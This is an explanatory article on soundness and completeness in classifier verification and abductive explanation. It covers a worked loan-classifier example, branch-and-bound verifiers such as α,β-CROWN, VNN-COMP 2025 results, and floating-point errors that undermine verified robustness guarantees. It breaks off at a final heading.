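# Soundness and completeness in verifying and explaining classifiers

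## What soundness and completeness mean when reasoning about a classifier

A classifier is a function that gives every input exactly one class. Examples include a bank's program that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" and a neural network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, describe the inputs. Computer scientists reason about classifiers in two ways. In deductive verification, they try to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, for instance that no slight change to a given image alters its class. In abductive explanation, they start with one input and its class and look for features of that input that are enough to guarantee the class.

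Researchers judge tools for verifying and explaining classifiers by their soundness and completeness. Both terms come from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them. In the literature on classifiers, "sound" has kept a fairly stable meaning, but the definition of "complete" varies, so two tools that are both complete by their makers' definitions may give users quite different guarantees.

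### The loan classifier and the basic query

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines a classifier by a list of features, a set of possible values for each feature, a finite set of classes, and a function κ that maps every combination of values to a class. These combinations make up the feature space. The input domain, D, is the set of inputs that a claim about "every input" covers. D is often the whole feature space, but it can be smaller because some combinations of values may never occur.

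A very small classifier can illustrate nearly all the definitions. A bank records whether each loan applicant has a guarantor (x1), has a steady income (x2), and is free of arrears (x3). Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false. The bank approves the loan if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. The whole function fits in a table, where 101 means x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1.

| Input | Guarantor | Steady income | No arrears | Class |
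|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | refuse |
| 001 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 010 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 100 | yes | no | no | approve |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | approve |

The basic query in verification is whether κ(x) = c for every x in D that meets a stated condition. The inputs that meet the condition form the region. For example, the claim that the bank approves everyone with a steady income and no arrears has a region of two inputs, 011 and 111. The bank approves both, so the claim is true. Without the clause about arrears, the region grows to 010, 011, 110 and 111. The bank refuses 010, which makes it a counterexample, an input in the region where κ(x) ≠ c.

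For a neural network, the condition is usually that inputs lie close to a given input. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ask whether all inputs within a distance ε of an input x* have the same class as x*. Their networks compute one score per class and pick the class with the highest score, so the question is whether the score of x*'s class is at least as high as every other class's score throughout that region.

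We can answer any question about the loan classifier by checking all eight rows of its table, but this is impractical for much larger input spaces. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels if each pixel is either black or white, and infinitely many if brightness varies continuously. We therefore need a verifier, a program that reasons about a whole region of inputs at once, for instance by computing ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs.

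### Sound verifiers, and two kinds of complete ones

A verifier can answer a query with "yes" (the property holds), "no" (it does not hold), or "unknown", though the names for these answers vary. Under the usual definition, a verifier is sound if every "yes" is true. A stricter definition also requires every "no" to be true.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown", meaning that it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "yes" whenever the property is true. An ideal verifier meets both definitions, but a less than ideal one may meet only one of them.

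| Procedure | Is every "yes" true? | Does every true property get a "yes"? | Is "unknown" ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "unknown" to everything | yes | no | no |
| Try some inputs; answer "no" if one breaks the property, otherwise "yes" | no | yes | yes |
| Compute outer limits for the outputs; answer "yes" if they exclude a violation, otherwise "no" | yes | no | yes |
| Try every input; answer "yes" if all pass, otherwise "unknown" | yes | yes | no |
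| Try every input; answer "yes" if all pass, otherwise "no" | yes | yes | yes |

The procedure that tries only some inputs deserves particular attention because it resembles ordinary testing. Suppose it checks the false claim that the bank approves everyone with a steady income, and happens to try 011, 110 and 111. All three pass, so it answers "yes". Szász and colleagues point out that any heuristic search for counterexamples becomes complete, in their sense, if it returns "yes" whenever it finds none, because it will never find a counterexample to a true claim. They add that the search must run the network in the form in which people will use it. This kind of completeness is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a "yes" reliable, since the procedure is unsound. The procedure also never answers "unknown", but it isn't complete for De Palma and colleagues because they let a verifier return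 "yes" only when it has a proof.

The procedure that uses outer limits fails differently. Its limits enclose everything the network can output in the region, and perhaps a good deal that it cannot, so they may leave room for a violation when there is none. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of some twenty methods, describes this case, in which the solver reports a violation although the property holds. The survey therefore requires a complete solver never to return "unknown" and to report a violation only when there is one. Termination, the requirement that the solver finishes after finitely many steps, is a separate property. A solver that meets all three requirements proves every true property, because it must finish and can neither answer "unknown" nor report a violation that doesn't exist.

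The converse fails. A procedure that tries every input but reports only successes proves every true property and answers "unknown" to every false one. Someone who knows how it works, and that it always finishes, can infer from "unknown" that the property is false, but still doesn't have a counterexample.

Definitions conflict on whether a false "no" makes a verifier unsound or incomplete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness, which it defines as requiring both valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Completeness there means reaching one or the other in finite time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, borrows the language of hypothesis testing and describes completeness as the absence of false alarms, so a false "no" makes a verifier incomplete. The disagreement matters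 less than it might, because most false alarms are easy to detect if the verifier returns the input on which it bases its "no".

A "no" that comes with a counterexample can be checked without trusting the verifier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives a simple example. The function is f(x) = x, and the claim is that for every x within 0.1 of 1 the output is at least 1. The counterexample is x = 0.99. To check it, one confirms that 0.99 lies within 0.1 of 1, runs the function once, and sees that the output, 0.99, is less than 1. A "yes" covers every input in the region, so no single run of the classifier can confirm it. Its user needs either a proof or grounds for relying on the program that claims to have found one. Most discussions of safety put soundness before completeness because a false "yes" looks just like a true one, whereas a verifier that answers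 "unknown" too often is a nuisance.

Real tools often give up one property to get the other. The 2019 survey lists ExactReach, which computes the exact set of outputs that a network can produce from the region. ExactReach is sound and complete, but it does not scale because the number of pieces it must track grows exponentially from layer to layer. AI2 uses a simpler set that encloses the exact one. It is sound and scales well, but it is incomplete. The survey also covers two versions of DLV, which searches for counterexamples layer by layer. The original program is complete but sound only under an assumption about its search tree, while the survey's own implementation is sound but incomplete.

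A method can also be incomplete because of how it encodes the problem. The textbook's approach translates the network and the property into a formula of linear arithmetic. If the formula is valid, the property is true. If the formula is invalid, we can conclude that the property is false only if we also assume that linear arithmetic can express every function in the network. De Palma and colleagues note that even a complete algorithm can end a query as "unknown" in practice, because verification takes exponential time in the worst case and people who run verifiers on large networks therefore set a time limit.

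### Deduction and abduction

Verification is a form of deduction. Its premises are a description of the classifier and a condition on the input, and it concludes that the classifier outputs a particular class. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Abduction starts from a conclusion and looks for something that would explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of the term. Most philosophers now use it to mean inference to the best explanation, which is a way of justifying hypotheses. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who coined the term, used it to mean a way of generating them.

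Igor Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Peirce's schema for abduction: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. A clerk who learns only that the bank approved a certain applicant might reason that a guarantor would make the approval a matter of course, so perhaps the applicant has one. The suspicion is reasonable but may be wrong, since the bank also approves applicant 011, who has no guarantor. For Peirce, abduction only begins an inquiry. The inquirer then deduces testable consequences from the hypothesis and uses induction to judge it by how many of them turn out true.

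Someone who asks for an abductive explanation of a classifier's decision already knows the whole input, including that applicant 111 has a guarantor. The hypothesis is instead that the guarantor alone was enough for the decision, which is a claim about every applicant who has one. This claim is an instance of the basic query, so a sound verifier can prove it. The name comes from logic-based abduction, which Marques-Silva describes in terms of a background theory, a set of hypotheses and a manifestation to be explained. An explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the manifestation. For a classifier, the theory is the description of κ, the hypotheses are the statements "feature i has the value it has in this input", and the manifestation is the class. The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory, because the actual input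 makes them all true at once.

*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives medicine as a typical field for abduction. A physician does not know which diseases the patient has, and a set of diseases may entail the symptoms and yet be absent, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Explaining a classifier involves the same backward search, from the class to what would force it, but without this uncertainty.

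Douven reports Harry Frankfurt's standard objection to Peirce's schema, that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so the inference cannot be what produces it. This objection also loses its force here, because the candidate hypotheses for a classifier with m features are already given. They are the 2^m subsets of the features, and the work is in testing them. But Douven also writes that hardly any philosopher of science still believes that entailing a fact is sufficient for explaining it, and this does apply to classifiers. A proof that the guarantor forces the approval establishes only an entailment, not whether an applicant would find it a satisfying account of the decision.

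### The explanations of one decision

Let v be the input to explain and c its class. A set S of features is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every x in D that agrees with v on the features in S. In other words, if these features keep their values in v, the class stays the same however the other features vary within D. Some papers call such a set a weak abductive explanation. An abductive explanation proper is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient. De Palma and colleagues use the term "robust explanations" and let the other features vary only within a small distance of their values in v, which amounts to choosing a smaller D.

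For applicant 111 there are eight sets to test.

| Features held at 1 | Inputs still possible | Refusals among them | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 000, 001, 010 | no |
| {1} | 100, 101, 110, 111 | none | yes, and minimal |
| {2} | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 010 | no |
| {3} | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 001 | no |
| {1,2} | 110, 111 | none | yes |
| {1,3} | 101, 111 | none | yes |
| {2,3} | 011, 111 | none | yes, and minimal |
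| {1,2,3} | 111 | none | yes |

Five sets of features are sufficient, and two of them are minimal: {1}, the guarantor, and {2,3}, the steady income and the clean record. The set {2,3} is minimal because neither feature suffices without the other, but only {1} is smallest, meaning that no other sufficient set has fewer features. The smallest explanation is no truer than the others, and {2,3} is more useful to an applicant whose guarantor is about to withdraw.

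Marques-Silva shows that, to establish that a sufficient set of features is minimal, it is enough to test the sets formed by removing one feature at a time, rather than every subset. Adding features to a sufficient set can only shrink the group of inputs still possible, so the larger set is also sufficient. If any smaller subset were sufficient, at least one of the sets missing a single feature would therefore be sufficient too.

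The counterpart is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class while all others stay as they are. In the same table, if only x3 is held, 001 is a refusal, so changing x1 and x2 together can alter the decision, which gives {1,2}. If only x2 is held, 010 is a refusal, which gives {1,3}. No single change is enough, because each of the sets {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2} is sufficient when held. Changing only x2 and x3 is not enough either, because the guarantor remains. Changing all three features can also lead to refusal, but {1,2,3} is not minimal. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1,2} and {1,3}, meaning the applicant would lose the loan by losing the guarantor along with either the income or the clean record.

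In this example, every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. This always holds, because if a set S had no feature in common with a contrastive explanation, one could hold the features in S fixed and still make the change that alters the class, so S would not be sufficient. Marques-Silva states the full result, which builds on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. One can therefore recover {1} and {2,3} from {1,2} and {1,3} alone.

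### What an explainer can guarantee

An explainer is a program that takes a classifier and an input and returns one or more sets of features. It is useful to distinguish four properties of explainers, compared with two for verifiers (soundness and completeness). *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives a version of each of the four as an axiom.

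For an explainer, soundness corresponds to the guarantee that every set it returns is sufficient. Marques-Silva's main complaint about the popular heuristic methods is that they lack this guarantee, and he illustrates it with an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one. The reason "steady income" for applicant 111 would have the same defect, because 110 and 010 both have a steady income but only 110 gets the loan.

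Minimality is a further guarantee that sufficiency does not imply. Marques-Silva discusses a decision tree for tic-tac-toe in which one input goes through five tests, each on a different feature, before it reaches its class. The path is a correct explanation of the class, and people often praise decision trees because such explanations are easy to read off them. But two of the five features suffice, and they form the only abductive explanation. In other trees, the redundancy can be arbitrarily large.

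A guarantee that the explainer always returns something is the weakest of all, and is meaningful only in combination with other guarantees. The full set of features is sufficient for every input, since only the input itself agrees with it on every feature. An explainer that answers {1,2,3} to every question about the loan classifier is therefore sound and always returns an answer, but it is about as useful as the verifier that always answers "unknown".

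The last guarantee is that the explainer eventually lists every explanation. This is what "complete" would most naturally mean for an explainer, but the Completeness axiom of Amgoud and colleagues requires all sufficient sets, minimal or not. An explainer that satisfies it must return {1,2} along with {1}, so completeness in this sense and minimality exclude each other almost by definition. Requiring all the minimal sets is more useful, and it is easy to do in the loan example, but larger classifiers may have too many to list. Suppose that a bank approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty criteria. For an applicant who meets all twenty, any ten of them form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 such explanations.

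De Colnet and Marquis give evidence that the time needed to list all abductive explanations of a decision can grow out of reasonable proportion to the length of the list, even for decision trees, which are among the easiest classifiers to analyse. An algorithm that listed them all in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the list would also solve a long-open problem about hypergraphs. This doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists, but it suggests that the number of explanations is not the only difficulty. Curiously, they also find that it is easier to list every minimal combination of feature values that forces the class than to list only those that match one given applicant.

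Each of the four guarantees also depends on which inputs "every" covers. Amgoud and colleagues study explainers that use only a sample, such as a bank's past applications, and their Validity axiom requires only that no input in the sample contradicts the explanation. Checking a candidate explanation against a sample takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of features, whereas the same check over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. But reasons that are valid within a sample can conflict outside it. Suppose the sample contains two applicants, 111, whom the bank approved, and 000, whom it refused. Within this sample, "steady income" is a valid reason for the approval and "no guarantor" is a valid reason for the refusal. Both reasons apply to a new applicant, 011, who has a steady income and no guarantor, even though they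 support opposite decisions.

Such a clash cannot occur over the whole feature space, because an input that fitted two sufficient sets for different classes would have to receive both classes. Clashes are hard to avoid when sufficiency is checked only on a sample. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer of this type can always return an answer, keep every answer minimal relative to the sample, and also rule out clashes. They do construct explainers that always answer and never clash, but these give up minimality relative to the sample. A set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient within any sample, so checking on a sample never rejects a good set, though it can accept a bad one. The search that answers "yes" when it has found no counterexample errs in the same way.

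An explainer that reasons about all inputs usually relies on a verifier, so the verifier's defects can affect the explanation. Suppose the explainer has reached {1,3} for applicant 111 and checks whether it can release x3. It can, but a sound verifier might return "unknown". A cautious explainer then keeps x3, and {1,3} is sufficient but not minimal. Now suppose the explainer has reached {2,3} instead, and an unsound verifier returns "yes" to the same query. The explanation becomes {2}, which is false because applicant 010 has the same value of x2 but is refused a loan. Sufficiency therefore depends on the verifier's soundness, and minimality on its completeness. For minimality, the verifier only has to prove every true property, because the explainer will then release every feature it can. Counterexamples are needed only to show someone else that the remaining features must stay.

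## Branch-and-bound verifiers: proving that a prediction cannot change

Most leading neural network verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds guaranteed to contain the network's output over the whole input region. If the bounds are too wide to settle whether the prediction can change, they split the problem into parts and bound each part separately. The most successful verifier of this kind in competition is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won the field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*.

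### Local robustness

Researchers most often use these programs to try to prove local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same class to that input and every other input within a distance ε. For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any single feature. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that uses small colour photographs and sets ε to 1/255. Each of a photograph's 3,072 brightness values can then move up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even if only whole steps count, there can be 3^3072 images within ε of the photograph, which is more than 10^1465.

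The loan classifier's features are all 0 or 1, so a natural distance is the number of features that change. At distance 1, the classifier is locally robust at 111, because the bank also approves 011, 101 and 110. It is not locally robust at 011, because the bank refuses 001 and 010. So proving local robustness for one applicant does not prove it for another.

For a network that computes one score per class, De Palma and colleagues reduce the question to the predicted class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the predicted class is c and f_i is the score of class i, the lead at an input x′ is the smallest value of f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) over all other classes i. The network is locally robust if the lead is positive throughout the region, so a verifier can answer "yes" as soon as it has a positive lower bound on the lead there.

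### Intervals and straight lines

Most of the networks in this research alternate between forming weighted sums and applying the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each sum. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without the bend at 0, the whole network would be one linear function, and its minimum would be easy to find.

Consider a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and suppose that the lead of the predicted class is

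y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, so y is always at least 0.5 and the property "y is above 0" is true. This is obvious in a formula this small, but a verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of ReLUs.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on each value in the network, one operation at a time. The input of each ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting both maximum outputs from 1.5 gives y ≥ −0.5. This bound is correct, but it allows a negative lead, so the answer is "unknown". The two outputs can never both be 1, because the first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Interval bound propagation does not account for this because it tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other.

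Linear relaxation keeps some of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that bounds on earlier layers show that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then lies on or below the line that joins its two endpoints, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU lies on or above the line λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. If the input bounds l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear between them and needs no approximation.

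In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). Their sum is 1 because the x terms cancel, so y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has one linear function of the input that lies below the lead everywhere in the region. It can easily minimize that function by setting each feature to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

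Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe linear relaxation as sound but conservative. If the property holds for the lines, it holds for the network, but the converse can fail. A second small network shows how. Let x again range from −1 to 1, and let

y = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The second ReLU is never larger than the first, so y is at least 0.2. To bound y from below, the verifier replaces the first ReLU with a lower line, λx, and the second with its upper line, 0.25(x + 1). This gives −0.05 + (λ − 0.25)x, which equals −0.05 at x = 0 for every λ, so no slope gives a proof. α-CROWN, one of the components α,β-CROWN is named after, uses gradient ascent to tighten bounds of this kind. In this example, the best slope is 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.05. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete.

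### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

Branch and bound removes the approximation where it prevents the verifier from reaching an answer. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. In De Palma and colleagues' version, it first searches each subproblem for a counterexample and returns "no" if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound resolves the subproblem. If the bound is 0 or less, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could still be either positive or negative and splits the subproblem into two, one in which that input is at least 0 and one in which it is negative. The ReLU is linear in both. When the list is empty, the verifier returns "yes".

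A single split at x = 0 proves the first example, even with plain intervals. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) is x, which is at most 1, and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y ≥ 0.5. The case x ≤ 0 is symmetric. The same split also proves the second example. If x < 0, both ReLUs are 0 and y is exactly 0.2. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is x, and the upper line for the second drops to 0.5x because its input now has a narrower range, so y ≥ 0.2 + 0.5x ≥ 0.2.

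The verifier has to use the condition on the sign as well as the simpler formula that it allows. Suppose the verifier in the first example replaced ReLU(x) with x but still let x range from −1 to 1. Intervals would again allow ReLU(−x) to reach 1, and the bound would stay at −0.5. With one input, the verifier can solve this by narrowing the range of x. Deep inside a network, however, the sign of a ReLU depends on all the features, so fixing it does not simply narrow the range of any one of them. β-CROWN, another component of the program, builds these conditions into the calculation of the bounds. Verifiers can instead split the range of an input feature, but De Palma and colleagues prefer to split on ReLUs because it works better when there are many features.

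The search for counterexamples usually follows the gradient. Projected gradient descent, a common method, starts from an input in the region, repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the lead, and returns it to the region whenever it leaves. If x could range from −2 to 2 in the first example, a search that started at x = 0.1 would move right until it reached x = 2, where y is −0.5. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, but finding one ends the query at once, however many subproblems are still on the list.

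Splitting restores completeness because a network has only finitely many ReLUs. Once the verifier has fixed all their signs, the lead is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming can find its exact minimum. If the minimum is positive, the subproblem is settled; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. With n ReLUs there are at most 2^n combinations of signs, so the process must end. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use rounded numbers. It also fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no linear pieces, so splitting their range tightens the approximation but never makes it exact.

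### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, with rules for ReLUs. Szász and colleagues credit the same work with proving that the verification problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

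The proof works by turning logical formulas into networks, and the loan rule can serve as an illustration. The bank approves if x1 is 1 or if x2 and x3 are both 1, which amounts to two clauses that must both hold: "x1 or x2" and "x1 or x3". ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is 1 if the first clause fails and 0 if it holds. The output

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x3)

is therefore 1 for applicants whom the bank approves and 0 or less for the others. To ask whether any combination of features satisfies both clauses is to ask whether the claim "y1 is always below 1" has a counterexample.

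A network also accepts fractions, and setting every feature to 0.5 would make y1 equal to 1 without describing any applicant. A second output can rule this out by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all features. For x between 0 and 1, this term is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so the sum is 0 only if every feature is 0 or 1. A formula with c clauses and v variables thus becomes a network with c + 2v ReLUs. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also be fast at 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part clauses can be true.

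Other early verifiers translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a yes-or-no variable for the sign of each ReLU's input. Szász and colleagues note that some of them first ran a fast, incomplete method to settle as many signs as possible, which left fewer of these variables. In 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues described verifiers of both types as forms of branch and bound. Starting in 2021, α-CROWN moved part of the process to graphics processors, which can bound many subproblems at once, and β-CROWN then moved all of it.

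The present program combines these lines of work. It still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and it adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. Its newest part in 2025, Clip-and-Verify, removes portions of a subproblem that need no further checking. The developers report that it cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half when they verified functions that certify a controller's stability.

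Results on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, show the progress since Reluplex. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of signs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times for the 186 queries in the benchmark ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware must account for some of the gain, though nnenum solved them without a graphics processor.

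### When time runs out

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and ACAS Xu shows that typical cases can be much easier. Verifiers still use time limits because of the worst case. De Palma and colleagues' procedure checks the clock before each split and returns "unknown" once the time is up. Some verifiers limit the number of splits instead. Either way, the procedure stays sound, because it still returns "yes" only when it has settled every subproblem. But it is no longer complete under either definition, since it may fail to prove a true property or to find a counterexample to a false one.

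A longer time limit often helps less than expected. If the bounds are too loose to settle any subproblem early, each further level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, so doubling the time allows only about one more level.

PyRAT is a verifier from the French research institute CEA List. Its developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it will always answer "yes" or "no" given enough time. The 2025 competition, however, tested it on 100 networks that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester had built from random 3-SAT formulas, half of which were satisfiable, and PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs. This imbalance is natural because a proof requires the verifier to close every branch, while a counterexample is a single input.

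Whether a verifier finishes in time can depend on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose signs the initial bounds leave undetermined. On a benchmark that mixes such rewritten networks with their originals, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries and PyRAT 35%. Programs that explain a decision by calling a verifier once for each feature reach the time limit far more often than a user with a single query.

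### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the presentation of the seventh edition's results for July 2026 in Lisbon. In the 2025 edition, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. Each benchmark had a total time limit of six hours for all its queries. Guessing was a poor strategy because a correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" earned 0.

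The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (classifying sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (avoiding collisions) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers (photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
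| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, but some of that network's 18 queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are far smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed most of the queries that a simple attack or plain linear bounds could settle. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that plain CROWN could verify.

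Such choices make any overall rate hard to interpret. On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. safeNLP supplies 40% of those queries, and without it the rate is 92%. All but one of the 124 unsolved queries come from three benchmarks of image classifiers.

Counting wrong answers is even harder, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the queries. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a "no" only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample. They then found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with a strict check and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

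| Tool | Queries counted as solved, strict check | Answers counted as incorrect, strict check | Answers counted as incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The counts of incorrect answers include any "no" that lacked a counterexample, so not all of the counted answers are false. SobolBox's high counts are unsurprising, since it samples inputs and answers "yes" when the samples give high confidence that no counterexample exists. Its author calls these answers unsound. NNV's 19 incorrect answers are all on CIFAR-100. They may come from a statistical method that NNV can use for some problems and that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

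SoundnessBench, one of the regular benchmarks, tests for false proofs. Its designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 queries where projected gradient descent has difficulty finding it, so any claimed proof should be false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and claimed 18 proofs. The 30 false proofs from NeuralSAT and CORA still earned points under the strict check, even though α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to all 50 properties under the same scoring. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers where they exist.

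α,β-CROWN's clean record is good evidence of its soundness, with two reservations. Its own developers designed SoundnessBench, although it also answered all 100 of Manino's queries correctly. And on ordinary benchmarks, a false "yes" goes unnoticed unless some other tool finds a counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce a proof with every "yes", which would let others check the answer without having to trust the program that gave it.

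## Verified networks that fail when deployed: floating-point errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds almost every intermediate result, so a proof about the exact function may not hold for the rounded one. The two functions are usually very close, but even a tiny difference can break a guarantee that covers every input within some distance of a given input, and anyone who controls the network's weights can make the difference large.

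### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which represents each number as a whole number multiplied by a power of 2. The whole number can have up to 24 binary digits in single precision and 53 in double precision. Single precision can therefore represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but just above that only the even ones. Evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision gives 0, because the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

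The order of the operations also affects the result. If the computer subtracts before it adds, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 comes to 1 even in single precision. Each neuron in a network adds up many weighted inputs, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and how parallel units share the work. On some systems it changes from run to run. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, even if we treat a + b and b + a as the same.

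The small network for the loan rule is not affected by this, because its features are 0 or 1 and every intermediate value is a small whole number. But suppose the bank switched to a points system, with 0.1 for a guarantor, 0.2 for a steady income and 0.3 for a clean record, and approved only totals above 0.6. In exact arithmetic the highest possible total is 0.6, so the claim that the bank refuses everyone is true. But double precision cannot store these decimals exactly, and (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.6, so the bank approves applicant 111. If its computer computes 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) instead, the bank refuses the same applicant.

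### The first false guarantees

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can undermine a guarantee in either the network's execution or the verifier's calculations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to search systematically for guarantees that fail this way. They trained robust networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

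Jia and Rinard's search relies on the continuity of the exact network. As an input moves gradually from a point where the prediction is robust to one that belongs to a different class, the smallest lead within ε of it changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but as close to 0 as we like. A correct verifier certifies the input at that point as robust, yet a tiny rounding error can change the predicted class of another input within ε of it. Jia and Rinard looked for such inputs by adjusting the brightness of ordinary images. They ran each network with five implementations of convolution available through the software library PyTorch, and constructed pairs of images that refute MIPVerify's results. They searched separately for each implementation because each rounds differently.

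According to Szász and colleagues, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks in 2021 that exploit numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers use. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it succeeded against three of the eight verifier configurations for which they obtained a result. All three use such software. The attack failed against the configurations that rely on carefully rounded bound propagation, but careful rounding inside the verifier solves only half of the problem.

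### Theoretical and practical soundness

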